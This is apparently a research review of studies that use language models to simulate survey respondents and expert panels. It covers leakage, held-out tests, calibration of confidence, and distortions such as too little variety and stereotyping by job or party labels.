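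Testing on new experts is the right way to check whether a digital twin method works for people outside the original sample. But the test is easier than it seems, because the average rating of every option is already in the data. If 41 of 51 experts have rated an audit rule, their average is a good guess for the other ten, and an agent that has seen it can predict their ratings without assessing the rule.

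The purpose of simulating ratings is usually to estimate the average expert rating of a new policy, so the agents have no existing average to copy. Only tests on held-out options or new policy fields reproduce this situation, so only they are evidence of how well agents would rate new policies. Held-out options can still be too easy to predict. If researchers hold out a statement about testing models for dangerous capabilities but leave in one about assessing risks before release, the agent has nearly seen the answer. Holding out a whole field avoids this problem, for example by building agents from ratings of labour policy and testing them on AI licensing.

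The choice of test can change which model looks best. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a small specialised model with two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On questions from survey families in its training data, the small model misplaced 6.1% of answers (the total variation distance), level with the Claude models. On new questions it misplaced 4.7%, while the Claude models misplaced 3.7% and 3.3%. Error also varies by topic. In the Baltimore study, GPT-4.1's average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.05 for questions about connectivity and 0.17 for those about the neighbourhood.

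The sample size in these harder tests is the number of options, not the number of agents or experts. With 22 questions, the 95% interval around the Baltimore correlation of 0.71 ran from 0.34 to 0.90. A test on the six policies in the survey by Karger and colleagues would have too small a sample to show much.

### Training leakage

Withholding an option's ratings from the prompt is not enough if they were in the model's training text, because the model may match the experts by recall. This problem, called training leakage, is a serious risk for expert ratings because researchers publish them. The results of the survey by Schuett and colleagues have been online since 2023, so a current model may have memorized which practices were rated highest. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, requires only that the training data and evaluation sample not overlap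 for a test of prediction to be valid.

To avoid testing a model on survey results it saw in training, researchers usually use surveys published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. They can also score the model on options from before and after that date and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Gürdal and Torul did this and found a drop in one of the two models they examined. A drop could have other causes, since recent questions may be more contested. Using surveys from after the cutoff also doesn't help if the agent can search the web.

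On 8 July 2026, Bafna and colleagues publicly registered GPT-4.1's predictions for that year's Baltimore survey, along with their hypotheses and statistical tests. The questionnaire was final but nobody had answered it yet, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Each of their 1,271 agents had one resident's profile and answers to 258 questions from the year before. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving those out raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.80, so old answers don't explain the result.

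The simulated distributions still differed significantly from the real ones on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, the agents put 85% of residents in the "walks a few times a week" category, but the true figure was 16%. Anyone planning an expert survey on policy could copy this design with little extra work by registering the simulated ratings before sending the invitations.

### Checks that need no human ratings

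Some tests are possible before any expert has answered. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had nine models rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups, on a six-point scale, while playing a man, a woman or an average person. They checked whether the ratings were logically consistent. For example, if simulated men average 2 and simulated women average 4, the average person's rating must fall between 2 and 4. A stricter version requires a single mix of men and women to account for the average person's ratings on every claim about a topic.

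Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 placed the average person's rating between those of men and women on at least 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter test. Some failures probably come from noise, because when a model gives men and women almost the same rating, a small random change is enough to push the average person's rating outside that range.

Neumann and colleagues also compared the ratings with what a sensible person would expect. For example, men's and women's ratings should differ on claims about abortion but not on the claim that a circle is round. No model met both expectations without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet all the expectations but lowered its score on the basic consistency test from 44% to 19%.

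These checks would transfer easily to policy panels. A researcher could test whether the "average expert" falls between the simulated academics and the simulated lab employees, or whether agents differ on licences but not on something trivial. Failure is a good reason to stop early, but passing, as Neumann and colleagues say, shows only that the approach is viable enough to test further. A rater that always answers "agree" passes both consistency tests, because every mix of identical ratings gives the same average. A panel that rates every option half a point too high can also pass the expectation tests, because the differences between groups stay the same.

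## What comparisons with real experts have found

To fully test survey-calibrated raters, researchers would survey experts on a set of policy options, build agents from the answers, have the agents rate options whose ratings they have never seen, and compare the agents' ratings with the experts'. No published study appears to have done all of this with experts. Existing comparisons each cover some of these steps, and most test something easier than rating a new policy.

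*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) is the closest study, but it used members of the public rather than experts. Researchers adjusted a language model to match lay people's ratings of the severity, magnitude and plausibility of written scenarios about AI. On separate test scenarios, the model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 to 0.79. The researchers then used the model in a larger simulation to score policies by how much harm they would prevent.

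Those correlations describe the crowd as a whole, because individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another (their average inter-rater reliability was 0.07). By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need about 22 such people for even a perfect rater's expected correlation with its average to reach 0.79. The lay raters also rated scenarios, so their answers don't show directly whether they would score the policies as the model does.

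### Economists and a bare role prompt

In the largest comparison with real experts, by Gürdal and Torul, 15 models voted on 885 propositions from the Clark Center's polls. Between November 2011 and January 2026, 179 economists had given 45,983 answers to these propositions, or about 52 per proposition. The models had only a role prompt and no information about these economists, so the study measures how well a model reproduces the profession's opinions from its training.

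The table compares an older and a newer model from four of the five developers. Exact match is measured against the economists' most common answer, and correlation against their average answer.

| Developer | Older model | Exact match | Correlation | Newer model | Exact match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 0.51 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 0.78 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 61.4% | 0.66 | GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 0.73 |
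| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8% | 0.58 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 0.75 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 59.3% | 0.68 | Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 0.66 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest exact-match rate, at 64.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.78. Exact-match rates hardly improved between generations, and Grok's got much worse. Correlations rose substantially for Google's and Anthropic's models, so the newer models seem better at judging how strongly the profession leans, even when they miss its most common answer.

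A typical economist on the panel chose the most common answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did so more often. The average correlation between two economists' votes was 0.374. With about 50 economists per proposition, that implies a noise ceiling of roughly 0.98 and a correlation of about 0.60 between one economist and the average of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore predicts the panel better than a typical member would, but it leaves about two-fifths of the variation in the panel's average unexplained.

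Accuracy also depended on the field. On questions about health, education and welfare, the models answered "agree" 72.4% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the economists. On international economics and macroeconomics, the models answered "disagree" about 28% of the time, roughly twice as often as the economists. These errors go in opposite directions, so averaging across fields hides them.

Pairs of models gave the same answer to 69.4% of propositions, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists. Agreement was almost the same between models from the same developer (70.8%) as between models from different developers (69.2%), which fits the earlier evidence that mixing developers adds little diversity.

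Gürdal and Torul used one wording of the prompt and turned off extended reasoning, except in two DeepSeek models that always reason at length. Neither did well, and DeepSeek Reasoner had the second-lowest exact-match rate (51.6%). Newer models have since replaced most of the 15 models. A current model with extended reasoning might do better, but there is little reason to expect a large increase in exact matches because the gains between generations have been small.

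### Questions on which economists disagree

The models matched the economists less closely on propositions published after 2019, and least closely on those from 2024 and 2025. One possible reason is that the models' training text contained less about recent questions. Another is that recent questions, such as how to regulate digital assets, divide economists more.

Gürdal and Torul used a regression to test whether models make larger errors on more recent propositions. They averaged the error of the 15 models, measured in scale points from the economists' most common answer, and found that it grew by 0.007 points a year. When the regression also included the standard deviation of the economists' votes and the share who chose "uncertain", the yearly increase shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Error rose by 0.43 points for each extra point of standard deviation,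 so a proposition with a standard deviation of 1.0 would have an error about 0.2 points higher than one with 0.5. They conclude that models fail on contested propositions rather than on recent ones.

The conclusion is plausible, but the regression with both measures of disagreement explains only 8.8% of the variation in the models' error, so most of that variation has some other source. Part of the effect also comes from the benchmark. If 40% of economists say "agree" and 38% say "uncertain", a slightly different panel might have had a different most common answer, and any rater will miss more often. The economists also agreed with one another less on such questions. Gürdal and Torul sorted the propositions into three equal groups by how much the economists disagreed.

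| Pair giving the same answer | Most settled third | Most contested third |
|---|---|---|
| Two economists | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Two models | 79.6% | 61.0% |

The results in the bottom row are more worrying. On the questions that split the profession most, two models still gave the same answer 61% of the time, about twice as often as two economists. The models settle on one position where economists hold several. Policymakers mostly need help with contested options, since they have little reason to commission a panel on one that everyone supports. The 65% exact match across all propositions therefore overstates how well these models would do on the contested ones. In some groups of related questions, mostly in finance and macroeconomics, accuracy fell below 40%.

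The study's check for training leakage used propositions from 18 months on either side of a model's training cutoff. It covered only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because newer models had too few propositions after their cutoffs. Gemini's error jumped by 0.213 points at the cutoff (p = 0.028), which suggests that its answers to propositions from before the cutoff partly reproduced published results. Claude's error fell by 0.053 points (p = 0.664). With two tests, the chance that at least one would give a p-value of 0.028 or lower by luck is about 5.5%, so the Gemini result is suggestive at best. Gürdal and Torul also point out that the Claude result does not rule out a jump.

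### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

Each model also gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. If these scores were reliable, researchers could accept the high-confidence ratings and send the others to human experts.

Gürdal and Torul treated a confidence of 7 as a 70% chance of matching the economists' most common answer. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between confidence and the actual match rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

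| Rater | Average confidence | Exact match | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.192 |
| Human economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.218 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.391 |

All 15 models were overconfident on average, yet 13 of them had a lower calibration error than the economists. This doesn't mean that the models know their limits better, because calibration here depends on agreement with most of the panel, while an economist's confidence is about whether their own opinion is right. An economist who firmly holds a minority view therefore counts as badly calibrated. Consistent with this, economists who reported the highest confidence matched the panel less often than those who reported moderate confidence.

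A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence is uninformative. If it always reported a confidence of 6 and matched the panel on 60% of propositions, its calibration error would be 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which ratings to check. A better test is whether the model matches the panel more often when it reports higher confidence.

The link between confidence and match rate varies a lot between models. Each extra point of confidence went with a match rate about 12 percentage points higher for Grok 4 and about 7 points higher for GPT-5.1. For Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increase was 1 to 2 points and not statistically significant. On the most contested third of propositions, the increase was 16.5 points for Grok 4, 11.5 for GPT-4o and 7.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but less than half a point for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

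Grok 4 was overconfident by 18 points on average, but its confidence scores were still the most informative. Researchers with some expert ratings could correct that kind of overconfidence by learning which match rate goes with each score. This correction doesn't work when the scores barely vary. Claude 3 Haiku's scores varied about as much as an even choice between two numbers would, while the economists used nearly the whole scale.

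Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence when economists disagreed, by about 2.5 points out of 10 for each extra point of standard deviation in their votes, while Grok 4.1 lowered its confidence by only 0.7 points. Anyone who wants to use a model's stated confidence to decide which ratings need a human check would have to test that model first.

### Security staff and AI safety documents

Giarimpampa and colleagues tested how well models simulate the staff of security operations centres, who publish much less about their daily work than the economists did about their opinions. They used six models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models), all without web access or example answers.

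The first test compared simulated individuals with six recruited professionals: two managers, two analysts and two specialists. The questionnaire asked about the use of AI in their centres, what it had changed and what obstacles it faced. Each model played all six people ten times, using details such as their role, industry and size of organisation. The simulated answers had little in common with the real ones, and in most cases the overall similarity between a model and the humans was zero. Different models also disagreed with each other.

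However, the test was nearly impossible to pass. Some questions concerned the respondent's own workplace, such as how far it had automated its work, which no one could infer from a job title and an industry. The six humans also differed widely from one another. The result is weak evidence about whether a model can predict what security staff think of a proposal, and six people would be too few to settle the question.

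The second test was fairer. The models had to reproduce the percentages from a published study of 20 practitioners' views on security alarms. The models looked close to the humans when scored by 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most looked poor when scored by the chi-square divergence. The chi-square divergence squares each gap between the model's percentage and the human one, then divides by the human percentage, so errors on rarely chosen options count heavily.

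Suppose one of 20 practitioners (5%) chose an option and the model predicted 25%. On a question with two options, the first score would be 0.94 and the second, the chi-square score, would be 0.54 for the same mistake. Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute the gap to models giving too much weight to options that few practitioners chose. But with only 20 respondents, the option's real popularity could easily be 10% or 15%, so the chi-square score would be low partly because of noise in the human sample.

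In the third test, the researchers used the annual surveys of security operations centres by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, for every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. They told the models which year to simulate and added an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Agreement with the real percentages was low in every year. The models gave much the same answers for each year, while the practitioners' answers changed. Agreement was no better for surveys published before a model's training cutoff, which suggests that leakage did not inflate the results but also raises doubts about the models' knowledge of the field.

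Experts change their minds about policies as technology changes, so a model whose picture of a profession stays fixed would mostly repeat the old survey when simulating a new round. The models are old and had very little information to work from, but the researchers' recommendation to use simulated answers for testing questionnaires and generating hypotheses is reasonable on this evidence.

The comparison closest to AI policy is by the Japan AI Safety Institute. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, had five open-weight models compare pairs of policy documents on 15 topics, such as incident reporting and transparency. For each topic, a model summarized both documents and scored their similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the document pairs by hand. Both pairs included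 the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, one with a 2023 White House document and the other with the White House's 2025 *America's Action Plan*.

The models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average. Semitsu and colleagues published every human score, which allows two comparisons. Two of the researchers differed from each other by 0.78 points on average, and a rater that gave every topic a 2 would have differed from them by 1.11 points. The models therefore ranged from about as accurate as this constant guess to clearly less accurate.

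Semitsu and colleagues suspect that the models lacked a detailed scoring guide and worked examples, which seems likely, since "partial overlap" and "limited overlap" are very open to interpretation. The human scores are not entirely independent of the models, because the researchers saw the models' summaries before scoring. The study also measured similarity between documents rather than the merit of policies, so it is better evidence about how models use a numerical scale than about their policy judgement.

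*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that models can stand in for such surveys when a shock disrupts the usual ways of measuring. The researchers asked models which of two government agencies people perceive as more liberal, rather than having them rate agencies on a scale. The models answered freely, and a follow-up question extracted their choice. Comparing options in pairs could also help with policy ratings, because it avoids the problem of the missing "strongly agree". But journalists and scholars have written about agencies' reputations for decades, while a new policy option has no such record.

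### Finance chiefs with a record of earlier answers

All the models so far, apart from the one aligned with lay ratings, worked without the experts' own answers. The best test of what those answers add comes from Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026). *CFOs Meet LLMs* uses the CFO Survey, a quarterly survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. One question asks respondents to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-5.4 predict each of 6,075 answers that CFOs of public companies gave between 2002 and 2025.

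The prompt described the person and the company in up to 12 fields, such as industry, revenue and headquarters. It also included up to 12 of the person's answers from the previous three years and the model's own earlier predictions for that person. The model could search the web but was instructed to ignore anything published after the survey date. Its predictions for early 2020, just before the pandemic, showed no drop in optimism, so the instruction seems to have worked at least for that period. Leakage is less of a concern than in the other studies because nobody publishes individual finance chiefs' answers, and Duke's contract with OpenAI keeps the data out of training.

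Over all 6,075 answers, the model's predictions explained 27% of the variation. They were typically off by about 15.1 points, compared with 17.6 for guessing the average for everybody. The share of variation explained was much higher for people with a long record.

| Earlier answers available | Number of responses | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,237 | 10% |
| One to three | 2,236 | 33% |
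| More than three | 1,602 | 49% |

People who answer often might simply be easier to predict, so the researchers also regenerated the predictions for 3,594 responses with parts of the prompt removed.

| What the prompt contained | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
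| Everything | 37.5% |

A few of the person's earlier numerical answers helped the model about three times as much as all the information available to it about the company and the economy. The company profile helped only when the model also had those earlier answers.

Earlier answers had an even larger effect on the spread of predictions. Within a quarter, predictions varied 90% as much as the real answers for people with earlier answers on record, but only 26% as much for first-time respondents, because the model gave nearly all of them the same score. Graham and colleagues warn that extending the method to many new companies may therefore give unreliable results.

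For people who had also answered in the previous quarter, the model's prediction helped explain their current answer even when the regression included their previous one, so the model was not just repeating it. The prediction still helped after the researchers allowed for each company's usual level of optimism and the general mood in each quarter. With all of these adjustments, a prediction 10 points higher went with an actual answer about 3 points higher. The model therefore picks up some of the changes in a person's views, though most of the predictable part comes from knowing how optimistic they usually are.

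On other questions, the model explained 24% of the variation in respondents' optimism about their own companies but only 7% of the variation in expected revenue growth. The researchers attributed the difference to growth forecasts being much more volatile. Finance chiefs also know about pending orders and internal plans that a model has no access to.

Averaged over each quarter, the model's predictions tracked finance chiefs' optimism better than a consumer confidence index and professional growth forecasts did. The index and forecasts together explained 32% of the movement in average optimism, and adding the model's average raised this to 72%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model's prompts included finance chiefs' recent answers, which were not part of the other two indicators. The model's quarterly average also varied more than the finance chiefs' did, with a standard deviation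 of 9.5 points against 6.7.

The main limitation for policy ratings is that the question never changed, so the model was predicting a person's answer to a question that person had often answered before. An agent rating a new policy option has only the expert's answers to other questions, so it would probably achieve less than the 49%.

### Forecasters and the value of last quarter's median

Hansen and colleagues report the best results, but they measured success differently, by comparing forecasts with later outcomes. They simulated professional forecasters predicting US economic variables for the current quarter and the next four. For real GDP and unemployment, the simulated forecasts were more accurate than the human ones in 63% to 81% of the surveys.

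A rater that is more accurate than the forecasters must disagree with them, and that disagreement is an error if the goal is to simulate their views. In most cases, nobody can later determine whose policy ratings were right, so agreement with the experts is usually the only available test.

The accuracy probably comes from the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, which the prompt included along with each forecaster's background and the latest economic data. The median of about 40 forecasts cancels much of the forecasters' individual error, though not any bias they share, and it reflects knowledge that researchers cannot observe. The model therefore starts with a good forecast and only has to update it with three months of new data.

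Hansen and colleagues removed each part of the prompt in turn and measured how much the error for real GDP increased.

| Removed from the prompt | Increase in average error |
|---|---|
| Forecasters' personal characteristics | 4% to 15% |
| Latest economic data | 8% to 37% |
| Previous median forecasts | 53% to 757% |

The ranges cover the different forecasting horizons. The smallest increase from removing the human forecasts is larger than the largest increase from removing anything else, and removing the personas had the least effect.

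At a conference in November 2025, Joan Paredes, the discussant for Hansen and colleagues, asked why only the language model should receive the human forecasts, and not other algorithms. An ordinary statistical model that combined last quarter's median with the new data might do just as well, in which case the language model would contribute little to the accuracy. A comparison with the old median left unchanged would also show how much the updating helps.

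Leakage is another possible explanation. The main model, GPT-4o mini, was trained on data up to October 2023, and the forecasts covered 1999 to 2023, so almost all the actual outcomes were public by then. Hansen and colleagues told the model to use only information available at the time of each forecast. They also asked it to recall past values, and its errors were 16 times as large as those of its forecasts for the current quarter. This is some reassurance, but a model that can't state a figure on request may still have learned that, say, 2009 was a bad year. Hansen and colleagues also ran a check on data from 2024.

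A similar study in Europe makes it less likely that recall of training data fully explains the results. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) replicated the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. GPT-4o played more than 2,000 personas and produced 118,400 forecasts. It was about as accurate as the human panel, and it stayed competitive in 2024 and 2025, which its training data did not cover.

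It is less clear whether the simulated forecasters disagree as much as real ones. Hansen and colleagues state in a summary that the simulated panel reproduces the spread of the human forecasts. Graham and colleagues, reviewing the same work, find the individual simulated forecasts visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables shown. The survey is anonymous, so Hansen and colleagues could not give each agent the past answers of the forecaster it simulated, and every agent saw the same median. That would tend to make the agents' forecasts more alike.

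For a new policy option, the closest equivalent to last quarter's median would be the panel's average ratings of similar options. These would give the model the panel's general leanings, but not its members' knowledge of the new option.

### Calibrated and uncalibrated raters

These studies used different experts, questions and models, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much calibration helps. Studies that changed only the human data are better evidence. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports one such test, on attitudes to retirement. It compared agents built from seven demographic facts per person with agents built from about 175 of each person's survey answers.

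| Study | Measure | Without people's answers | With people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Variation explained, same respondents | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Graham and colleagues | Spread relative to the real answers | 26% | 90% |
| Hansen and colleagues | Average error for real GDP | 53% to 757% higher | Baseline |
| *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* | Share of answers misplaced | Baseline | 29% lower on average |

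The second row compares first-time respondents with people who had answered before, so it is not a controlled experiment like the first. All the differences are in the same direction. In the retirement study, only the agents with survey answers reproduced statistically significant interactions between factors, though often with the wrong size or direction. Their ratings still clustered too close to the middle, and both kinds of agent were poor at telling time periods apart.

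The kind of human data mattered more than the amount of detail. Personal background did little to improve simulations of the finance chiefs or the forecasters, but an earlier answer to the same question, from the same person or from the panel, helped. Lin and colleagues' agents, which depended heavily on prior expectations, fit the same pattern.

With only a role prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a correlation of 0.78 with the average opinion of leading economists, and data on individual economists might not have improved that much. Using an uncalibrated model this way is inexpensive and may be enough for a rough ranking of familiar options. The case for calibration is much stronger when researchers want individual experts' views or the spread of opinion, because uncalibrated models gave almost every simulated expert the same answer.

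A survey-calibrated policy rater would have an expert's ratings of other options. That is more information than the model had about finance chiefs responding for the first time, and less than it had about those who had answered the identical question several times. If the finance chief results carry over, the rater would explain between 10% and 49% of the variation in individual experts' ratings of a new option. It would probably be near the top of that range for options that closely resemble ones the expert has already rated, and near the bottom for options that raise a new issue.

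## Systematic distortions when language models stand in for people

Comparisons with real experts are few and mostly small, so they give only a rough picture of how simulated raters go wrong. Researchers have run much larger tests with the general public and found several errors that recur across models and topics. These errors may not all affect simulated experts, because experts are better educated than the public, know more about the options and have often published their opinions.

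### Three tests with the general public

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins of 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. These people took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in the role of each person, with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in the prompt.

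The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes and used two main measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers rank people from low to high on a given question.

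| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over an empty persona, and its advantage over demographics was not statistically significant. It helped more with the correlation, which was still weak. If two people with similar demographics rate a policy 2 and 4, twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. All four twins are one point off, but the second pair is in the right order. Twins like these could help identify which experts are more favourable to a policy, but not how favourable they are.

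The average twin answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the average human answer. Peng and colleagues equate this to the error from surveying about ten people, so a survey of 20 real experts would probably give a better average than twins of this quality. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the overall results.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

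Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans who had answered 30 policy questions in a 2021 election survey, and had the models predict each answer. Claude 3 Haiku predicted individuals' answers best, getting 72% right. Gemini 2.0 Flash was best at estimating the share of people who supported each policy, with an average error of 8 percentage points, but it was off by 30 points on one question. The paper is an unfinished draft, and 18 models appear in its abstract but about 30 in its tables.

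### Too little variety

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. The nearly universal answers in the Pew study are probably an extreme form of the same problem. It can arise when the model gives its most probable answer for every simulated person of a certain kind.

Peng and colleagues explain the narrow spread as a default answer that personal information shifts only part of the way. The default reflects the text of a huge number of people. A simple way to write this is

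twin's answer = (1 − w) · b + w · h,

where b is the model's default, h is what the person would answer, and w is the weight on the personal information. Suppose the default is 4 and w is 0.3. A person who would answer 1 gets a twin that answers 3.1, and a person who would answer 5 gets one that answers 4.3. A gap of 4 points between the people has shrunk to 1.2 points between their twins.

A narrow spread is not always a mistake, however. A forecaster who knows little about each person should predict nearly the same answer for everyone. Let y be the real answers and ŷ the best possible predictions, meaning the average answer among people with the same record. Then the correlation between them is

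r = SD(ŷ) / SD(y),

where SD is the standard deviation. If the records support a correlation of only 0.20, the best predictions vary a fifth as much as real answers do. A researcher could restore the full spread by having each twin draw a random answer from the range that people with its record give, but the correlation would then fall to r², or 0.04.

Researchers therefore have to choose between predicting each expert's view as accurately as possible and simulating a panel that disagrees as much as a real one. This helps explain why the fine-tuned model that Ahn and colleagues examined had a more realistic spread of views but predicted individuals' views less accurately.

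This compression almost certainly affects simulated experts too, since it appeared in Mueller and colleagues' simulated panel and in the models' tendency to avoid "strongly agree" on the economists' propositions. It may even be worse for experts, because much of their disagreement comes from specialist knowledge that no survey has recorded.

### Stereotypes attached to labels

Models can overstate the differences between groups even when they understate the differences between individuals. Shor and colleagues compared how strongly each personal trait predicted support for a policy in real and simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party membership on every issue and made little accurate use of other traits. This is probably because text about politics describes the views of typical Democrats and Republicans far more often than those of individuals who differ from their party.

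A check on the overall spread can miss this. Suppose an expert panel with equal numbers of academics and company staff rates a policy from 1 to 5. The invented figures below show a real panel and a simulated one.

| | Average, academics | Average, company staff | Standard deviation within each group | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Simulated panel | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.45 | 1.01 |

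The real and simulated panels have the same overall average and almost the same total variance. But the difference between the groups accounts for 4% of the variance in the real panel and 80% in the simulated one. A policymaker who saw only the simulated panel would conclude that experts' opinions on this policy depend on who employs them.

Some simulations instead understate the differences between groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that a simulation called THESEUS pulled the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents towards an even split. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from unflattering results about simulated ones. Still, both errors can occur. A label with strong associations can exaggerate the differences between groups, while an unfamiliar question gives the model little information to draw on and may leave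 every group near the middle.

Peng and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by measuring how far apart different kinds of twin were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins with full records differed from demographics-only twins by 0.132, from empty personas by 0.175 and from the real people by 0.252. They conclude that the twins relied too heavily on demographics. The first two figures suggest that demographics accounted for much of what the full record added. The distance from real people is weaker evidence, because human answers contain a lot of unpredictable variation, so even an ideal predictor might be closer to another predictor than to the people themselves.

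When models simulate experts, the labels most likely to invite stereotyping are job titles and employers. Exaggerating their effect would seriously distort the ratings where most of the disagreement lies within groups, as it did in the economic forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. Stereotypes can also get the direction wrong. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, lab employees were more supportive than academics of labs scrutinising one another, but a model given only the fact that someone works for an AI company might well predict that they oppose outside scrutiny. Researchers can reduce the risk by leaving the employer out of some prompts and checking whether the ratings become more accurate.

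### Which groups models predict worst

Shor and colleagues compared three party groups and found that all but one of the models made their largest errors for Republicans. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model but the one they examined in most detail. The error is the gap, in percentage points, between real and simulated support for a policy.

| Group | People | Median error | Policies with the right majority |
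|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 9.1 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 9.1 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 15.5 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 28.8 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 27.3 | 50% |

The table only partly supports Shor and colleagues' conclusion that models do much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. The median error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for white Republicans, so party seems to matter more than rarity. But for half of the policies, the model put the majority of Black Republicans on the wrong side. Some of that may be noise in the survey, since only 121 people belonged to the group.

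Errors for different groups can cancel out in the total. The mean error was 10.3 points overall, but 17.6 for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. Verasight found a similar gap, with an error of 6.6 points overall but 10.4 to 13.8 points for the three party groups. A simulated panel could likewise estimate average support among experts well while misrepresenting academics, company staff and regulators.

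Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, and for people who attended religious services moderately often. They suspect that the training text represents some of these groups better. This is mildly encouraging for simulating experts, who are mostly educated and well paid. But the training text also covers some professions, such as economists, better than others, such as security staff.

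There are similar differences among economists. Gürdal and Torul compared how often models gave the same answer as individual members of the Clark Center's panels. All 15 models agreed more often with the American panel than with the European one, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2 percentage points. Thirteen also agreed significantly more often with Nobel laureates than with other economists on the same question, by up to 3 points. These gaps are small, but a simulated panel on European AI regulation might give slightly too much weight to the views of prominent Americans.

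The gap related to confidence is larger. For each extra point of confidence an economist reported on a ten-point scale, the models became 1.85 percentage points less likely to match that economist's vote, or about 7 points less likely at a confidence of 9 than at 5. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to confident economists often holding minority views. The models' avoidance of "strongly agree" probably contributes too, since confident people tend to choose the ends of a scale. Either way, a simulated panel is likely to miss confident dissenters, whose views a policymaker may most need to hear.

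### Changes in wording and order

A language model's answer might change when the facts in a person's profile are reordered. Shor and colleagues tested this with 200 survey respondents and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They shuffled the order of the facts in each profile 100 times, keeping the content and wording the same, and recorded the share of simulated respondents who supported each of the 30 policies.

Across the 100 runs, the gap between the highest and lowest support ranged from 6 points, for increasing border patrols, to 20 points, for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, which got between 21% and 41% support. A typical reshuffle had a much smaller effect, since the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 to 4.0 points. Some of that variation could be chance, because models don't always give the same answer to an identical prompt. If each of the 200 answers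 were a coin toss, support would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

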